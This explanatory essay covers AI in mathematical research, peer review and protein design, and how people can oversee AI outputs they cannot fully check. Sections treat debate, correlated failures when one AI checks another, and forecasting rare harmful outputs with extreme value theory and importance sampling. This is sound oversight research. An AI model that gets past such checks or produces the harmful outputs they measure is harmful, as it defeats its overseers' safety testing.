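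A Lean proof is easy to check, but someone still has to make sure that it proves the intended statement. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems that people had already written in Lean, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Adamczewski and Bloom looked more closely at the nine, which were statements from seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. The system had clearly resolved four of the seven. A fifth counts as solved under some readings of an ambiguous word, and the other two remain open.

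Checking was much harder when the proofs were in ordinary language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think on all 700 problems that Bloom's database listed as open in December 2025. An AI checker narrowed the answers to 212 candidates, which people then graded.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
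| Answers that passed the AI checker | 212 |
| Answers people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

Another 50 answers were valid but didn't address the intended question, often because a problem's wording accidentally made it trivial. Of the 13 meaningful answers, nine matched solutions already in the literature. Searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs, and the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the search went on. The researchers' own experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

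There were 53 candidates for every new solution. If each candidate had taken an expert five hours to review, experts would have spent about 265 hours for each new solution. A proof checker could have rejected the flawed arguments with almost no effort, but Feng and colleagues point out that it can't determine whether a problem is worded as Erdős intended or whether someone has already solved it.

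The models are far better now, but Tao expects the bottleneck to get worse as they improve. He describes a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance", in which AI produces proofs faster than mathematicians can check them, explain them and connect them to the rest of the subject. In his view, a correct proof doesn't have its full value until someone understands it.

### Ten problems and thirty referees

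First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids the literature problem by using questions whose answers have never appeared in public. Researchers contribute problems that they encountered in their own work and have already solved. The first round, in February 2026, was informal. AI companies could run their own systems, and OpenAI said that for some of its answers, people had picked the best of a few attempts.

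The second round, in June, was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) themselves ran four AI systems on ten problems, with no human help. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and at least two of them reviewed each answer. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

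According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system, ProofCouncil, got six or seven of the ten problems right, depending on how strictly one grades borderline cases. ProofCouncil is a "harness", a program that calls AI models many times and has them check one another's work. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, the model at its core, got four or five right by itself. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000.

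First Proof (2026) published a third round in October, which tested five systems on ten new problems. ProofCouncil got nine right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. A system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download, got none. Proofs could be up to 12 pages long, compared with eight in June, so easier problems probably don't explain the higher scores.

ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. The model alone solved seven problems at about $5 each, and the two extra problems the harness solved cost about $926 each. For $1,888, GPT-6 Astra could have been run 52 times, but someone would then have had to find the correct proofs among 520 answers. Adding a harness doesn't always help. MerLean, a harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, got only four problems right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

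The October round also deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer when unsure. Anthropic's entry, built on Claude Opus 5.5, answered only five of the ten problems and got three right. Its success rate was 30% across all ten problems and 60% across the five it answered. The first figure matters more to someone who wants the problems solved, and the second to someone who has to read the answers.

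### Problems that people have and haven't solved

The June round included each problem because a specialist had solved it, so the human score was guaranteed to be 100%. A Nature news report on the round said that the AI models hadn't matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but no model could have outscored them. On a list of open problems, the human score is zero, so a model that solves even one has done better than everyone who tried it.

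Suppose people have solved 60 of 100 problems. A model can solve 40 of those 60, and 15 of the 40 that people haven't solved.

| Problems on the test | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 that people have solved | 100% | 67% |
| The 40 that people haven't solved | 0% | 38% |
| All 100 | 60% | 55% |

The test on solved problems would show people far ahead, and the test on open problems would show the model far ahead, although they are nearly level. Neither test can therefore show who is the better mathematician. The bias comes from choosing problems for good reasons, since solved problems are certain to have a solution and the model can't have memorised the solution to an open one.

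First Proof's selection process also favoured problems that AI models had failed to solve. Before the June round, the contributors tried the problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the ten that stayed in the test. The organisers dropped two others after an AI system reduced one to a known result and found a reference that quickly led to a solution of the other.

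The human score of 100% is also a composite, since a different specialist or team solved each problem, with no deadline. One team worked on its problem for four or five months. No single mathematician could be expected to solve all ten in 24 hours, the time limit for the AI systems. Between them, the AI systems solved all ten problems in October, so their composite score would also have been 100%.

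People and AI also find different problems hard. In June, no system made real progress on a geometry problem that had taken its author about two weeks, spending a third of their time on it. But one system solved a problem about random processes that had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees.

Tests of open problems also leave out human successes. When Feng and colleagues wrote, Bloom's database listed 483 of its 1,179 problems as solved, nearly all by people. Excluding the solved problems leaves those that people found hardest or never seriously tried. People's failures are as poorly recorded as AI's. Richard Schwartz, who contributed a problem to First Proof, spent about four years, on and off, on the related conjecture that inspired it. That conjecture had been open for almost 50 years, and nobody knows how much time other people spent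 on it without success.

The choice of open problems also matters. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) took one conjecture at random from each of 200 recent mathematics papers. They gave these to three GPT models in turn, passing on only the conjectures still unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the model. The answers that passed covered about half of the conjectures, at a median cost of less than $2 in each round, compared with 3% of Bloom's selection at up to $300 each.

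The two figures aren't directly comparable, because no expert or proof checker confirmed the 200-conjecture results, and some were trivial. One "counterexample" was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably not meant to cover. Still, much of the difference must come from the problems. Most conjectures in new papers haven't resisted decades of effort, and some may have had only a few hours of anyone's attention.

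### When every test costs money

In laboratory science, ideas have to be tested by experiment, and each experiment costs money. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the results aren't due to the language model alone.

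Whether an 11% success rate is good depends on the price of a test. In a hypothetical example, the AI produces a design for $1, while a human specialist charges $500 per design but succeeds 20% of the time. For each, the expected cost of one protein that binds is the price of a design plus the price of a test, divided by the success rate.

| Cost of each test | AI, 11% success | Specialist, 20% success |
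|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9 | $2,500 |
| $200 | $1,827 | $3,500 |
| $2,000 | $18,191 | $12,500 |
| $100,000 | $909,100 | $502,500 |

When tests are free, as they nearly are for Lean proofs, the AI is much better value because its attempts are so cheap. Above about $610 per test, the specialist is better value because the saving on failed tests outweighs the fee. As tests become more expensive, the success rate matters more relative to the price of an attempt. The same reasoning applies to research ideas that take 100 hours each to carry out, and to the computing experiments in *TasteVal*, where making better choices saves more than reducing the cost of choosing.

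An average success rate can also mislead a laboratory that cares about one target. If every design has an 11% chance of binding, 26 designs give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the target is difficult and the chance is only 1%, the laboratory needs about 300 designs to reach 95%.

Binding is also only the first test a new medicine must pass. Suppose one binding protein in 20 works in animals, at $50,000 per study, and one in ten of those works in people, at $5 million per trial. A successful medicine then takes, on average, ten human trials, 200 animal studies and about 1,800 designs. At $200 per binding test, the total is about $60.4 million, of which the designs and binding tests account for less than $400,000. Doubling the binding rate to 22% would save only 0.3% of the total, while doubling the success rate in human trials would save half, because the laboratory would need half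 as many trials, animal studies and designs.

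## Which comparison matters when people must check outputs better than their own?

A clinical trial eventually shows whether a medicine works, but a person who approves an AI system's research plan or safety advice may have no such test. Reviewers may then lack the skill to judge the model's best outputs, and its worst outputs may be too rare to appear in any test.

### Producing and checking

Checking an output is often much easier than producing it. Multiplying two numbers can confirm a factorisation that took months of computing, and a program can check a Lean proof that the person using it could never have written. Checking is also easy if the work breaks into small steps that a reviewer can follow, or if a measurement can show whether the output is right.

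frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls problems with an easily verified numerical result "number-go-up tasks", and argues that people can delegate these even to an AI system they don't trust. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Anthropic chose tasks of this kind when it set AI agents to fix safety failures in a small model, so that a benchmark would decide whether a fix worked instead of a fallible person. A benchmark can still reward the wrong thing, as with over-optimisation against a scoring model.

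When only a person can decide, a reviewer who once made the results more accurate can start to make them less accurate as the model improves. Suppose a reviewer rejects 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and replaces each rejected answer with their own, which is right 80% of the time.

| Model's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% |
| 98% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 98.8% |

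The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but when the model is right 99.5% of the time, about 93% of the answers the reviewer rejects are correct. Rejections are still useful if they lead people to check the answer more closely instead of automatically replacing it.

The relevant comparison is with the best reviewer available in the time allowed, not with the average person. That reviewer may be far from the best in the field. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) recounts how the psychologist and journal editor Paul Bloom made this point about scientific peer review. Bloom would compare AI with the median reviewer, who is tired and works for free.

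### Can AI judge research proposals?

If reviewers can't keep up, AI might do some of the judging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, where no experiment had settled which were good. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

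Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Other experienced researchers would do so an estimated 77% of the time. For each proposal in a pair, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first one, then checked which proposal scored higher. The estimate rises to 83% when it includes only pairs in which another researcher scored both proposals, but that covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

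Fable 5's score could be mostly luck. A model that guessed would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points on 92 pairs, so the best of 19 guessing models would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence against luck, since Fable 5 scored only 48% with little reasoning, and more reasoning improved its score by a similar amount when it rated proposals one at a time. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on more general tests, scored near chance. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models also scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

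Models may also have applied the wrong standard. In 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although their instructions said not to. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same settings, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

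The benchmark has a ceiling, because the labels are themselves opinions. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

Agreement of 77% implies that *a* is about 87%. A model with perfect judgement would match only 87% of the labels, and the benchmark would count its other choices as errors. If the researchers share a mistaken preference, their agreement overstates their accuracy, and a perfect judge would match even fewer labels.

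A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% is therefore an estimate of what fairly junior researchers can do quickly. A senior researcher with a day to spend might do much better, but few organisations could spare that much senior time for every proposal.

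In *TasteVal*, by contrast, experiments showed whether a choice had been good, so models could correct a poor first idea, which they couldn't do in the other benchmark. The best model used its computing more efficiently than the best expert on each task. Feedback may explain the difference in results, but the two benchmarks also test different skills, so the contrast doesn't prove it.

### AI reviews against paid experts

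AI did far better at writing feedback on finished papers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve drafts. The human reviews were an unusually strong baseline. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high, and former journal editors thought the reviews were among the best they had seen.

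Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript, and GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the AI reviews with the 134 human ones. A review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review won in 132 pairs and the human review in none. In the other two pairs, GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order.

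A preference like this mixes quality with taste. Suppose the AI review is better by *d*, the judge has a bias *b* towards AI writing, and random error in the judge's comparison has standard deviation *s*. The judge then prefers the AI review with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d+b}{s}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The win rate depends on the sum of *d* and *b*, so even an overwhelming one can't separate them. Nor does it measure how much better a review is, since a very consistent judge (one with a small *s*) would choose a slightly better review every time.

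King and Worthington tried to reduce the bias by using a judge from another company, but models can prefer AI text whichever company's model wrote it. So they also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage after this change, and also among reviews of similar length. This is good evidence that style alone doesn't explain the result.

As a check on the AI judge, three former editors each compared ten pairs without knowing who had written which review. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 95%, and should be somewhat wider because only three people made all the choices. If the editors had favoured AI reviews as often as GPT-5.5 did, there would be only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of them rejecting four or more. The AI judge therefore probably exaggerated the lead, but the editors also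 preferred the AI reviews.

The editors hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but not whether it was true. GPT-5.5 didn't see the manuscripts in the main comparison either. In a later check where it did, the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

A separate audit compared the reviews' claims with the manuscripts. It marked 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims as wrong (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for human claims (15.9%). For oversight, these error rates are more useful evidence than the preferences because they depend less on a judge's taste. But the audit only counts errors that the manuscript contradicts. A reviewer's most valuable remark may be that the whole question is misconceived, which the manuscript can't confirm.

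The study also didn't test whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or whether AI should decide what to publish. Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. On *CMU Paper Reviewer*'s benchmark, GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers. That is a demanding standard, because if each paper had three human reviewers, an equally good model would rank first only about a quarter of the time.

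### Helping people judge

Researchers have also tried to help people judge better. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either decides between them. Researchers hope that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had human judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read, while models that could see the text argued for opposing answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But they lacked information rather than ability, and they could rely on quotations that a program had verified, whereas someone judging an advanced proof may not understand the passages quoted from it.

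In a 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people assessed disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who consulted a single adviser.

Debate works only if true arguments tend to win. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt this, because the number of claims a persuader made predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. A model that can overwhelm a champion debater might also overwhelm a judge.

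*TASTE* tested whether discussion helps people judge proposals. Researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Their overall agreement with outside researchers didn't rise after discussion, going from 53% to 49%. Agreement rose only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Discussion may therefore have done more to help researchers recognise when they were right than to improve their judgements. Strong-confidence judgements made up only 65 of 353 comparisons, so an organisation that trusted only those would still need another way to decide most cases.

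AI help is hard to evaluate when nobody knows the right answer. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, suggests that journals randomly vary which reviewers receive an AI report and compare how much reviewers disagree with and without it. This doesn't require knowing the true quality of any manuscript. But lower disagreement could mean either that the report helped reviewers find real problems or that they all copied its mistakes. Planting known errors in some manuscripts would help distinguish the two.

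### Failures too rare to test for

Even a perfect reviewer can't catch failures in outputs they never see. If each use of a model fails with probability *q*, independently, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is $1-(1-q)^n$, the same formula as pass@*k*.

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing one in 10,000 tests | Chance of one in a million uses | Average number in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
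| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 10 |

A one-in-a-million failure will almost certainly not show up in 10,000 tests, but it is more likely than not to happen within a million uses. Reviewing a random 10,000 of those million outputs wouldn't help much, since a single failure would have only a 1% chance of being among them.

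Setting $(1-q)^n$ equal to 5% gives about 3/*n* as the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with *n* clean tests. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

### Forecasting what the tests didn't show

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from far fewer tests. For each query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model failed. A query that has produced only safe answers can still have a *p* of one in a million, and some queries are much riskier than others.

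The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Just as averages of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve, the highest values from many different distributions tend towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and proceed in four steps:

1. They estimate *p* for each of, say, 1,000 test queries.
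2. They convert each *p* into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. They extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, by setting *S* to 1/*n*, and convert that score back into a probability.

The straight line means that $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. In this invented example, it shrinks by a quarter each time.

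| Number of queries | Forecast *p* for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

None of the 1,000 tests would be likely to produce a failure, but the trend is clear from the probabilities. If every query is answered once, the chance of at least one failure is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, which can be high even if no single query is very risky.

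The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% with 900 test queries and a target of 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

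However, some forecasts were far off, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Only ten queries determine the line, so one unusual query can change its slope a lot.

In most of these tests, the researchers also took the shortcut of calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging whole answers. In a smaller test that used full answers, they correctly predicted three times in four whether the highest *p* would exceed one half.

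The method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but users find new applications and attackers adapt. The researchers also checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a popular model answers billions. They expect the trend to continue that far, but the forecast, like an estimate of the best of a million attempts, depends on the shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

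### Rare answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address the first of the four steps, estimating *p* when it is tiny. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training, and drew 10,000 answers to each. They compared these with a single answer generated by always choosing the most probable token.

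| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama and Qwen are equally safe on a single answer, but Qwen is clearly safer over 10,000 answers, and Phi-4 is much safer than either. A test of typical answers would not have shown most of these differences.

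An automatic scorer decided which answers were harmful, and it sometimes makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. But Olmo's result of 17.9% suggests a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 50,000. If the scorer is equally accurate for every model, false alarms could explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

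Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of *p*.

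Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000 in the original model and one in ten in the unsafe version. In 500 draws, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Dividing the sum of these weights by 500 gives the original model's probability of one in 10,000. The original model itself would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers in 500 draws. In practice, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

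This lets researchers forecast from the probability of a harmful answer in any wording, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly relied on particular sentences. Angell and colleagues also found that innocently rewording a request could change *p* by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to real use. Estimates over many requests, however, helped predict both average and worst-case harm on new ones. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial systems often lack.

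### Don't people make terrible mistakes too?

People also sometimes do very poor work, so it seems fairer to compare a model's worst output in a million with the worst of a million pieces of human work than with a typical one. But a professional who handles 2,000 cases a year would take 500 years to handle a million, and few professions record their errors well enough for us to know what the worst would be.

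If people make a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 cases and a model does so once in a million, replacing the people would prevent nine catastrophes per million cases, so it would be a mistake to reject the model because testers had found one terrible output. But if AI also made the work so cheap that people requested 100 times as much of it, there would be 100 catastrophes instead of ten. The rate of catastrophes matters to someone choosing who does a fixed amount of work, while the total number matters to someone responsible for public safety.

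The main reply to the objection is that copies of one model can fail together. Suppose 500 professionals handle a million cases a year and between them make an average of one catastrophic mistake a year, with each mistake independent of the others. They make none in 37% of years, and ten or more about once in 9 million years. A single model handles the same cases perfectly in 9,999 years out of 10,000, but in the remaining year a hidden fault ruins 10,000 of them, or 1%. Both average one failure a year. The model has a much better record until the year it fails, and then there may be too few doctors, engineers or courts to repair the damage.

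Reviewing research carries a milder version of this risk. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026) analyses a conference where three AI systems reviewed papers and gave average scores of 2.3, 4.2 and 3.0. A journal that relied on the harshest system would be harsh to every author, whereas one harsh human reviewer affects only a few.

People can also fail together if they learned from the same textbook or follow the same faulty guideline. One advantage of a fault shared by copies of a model is that correcting it once can correct them all. How often models' serious failures coincide has to be measured, and probably differs between tasks.

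Shared failures matter most when one AI system checks another. If two reviewers each miss a share *m* of serious errors, and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that gets past both is

$$m^2+r\,m(1-m)$$

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors together let through only 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they miss exactly the same errors. A person who misses 30% is a much worse reviewer than either, but adding that person to a model that misses 10% reduces the errors let through to 3% if their misses are independent.
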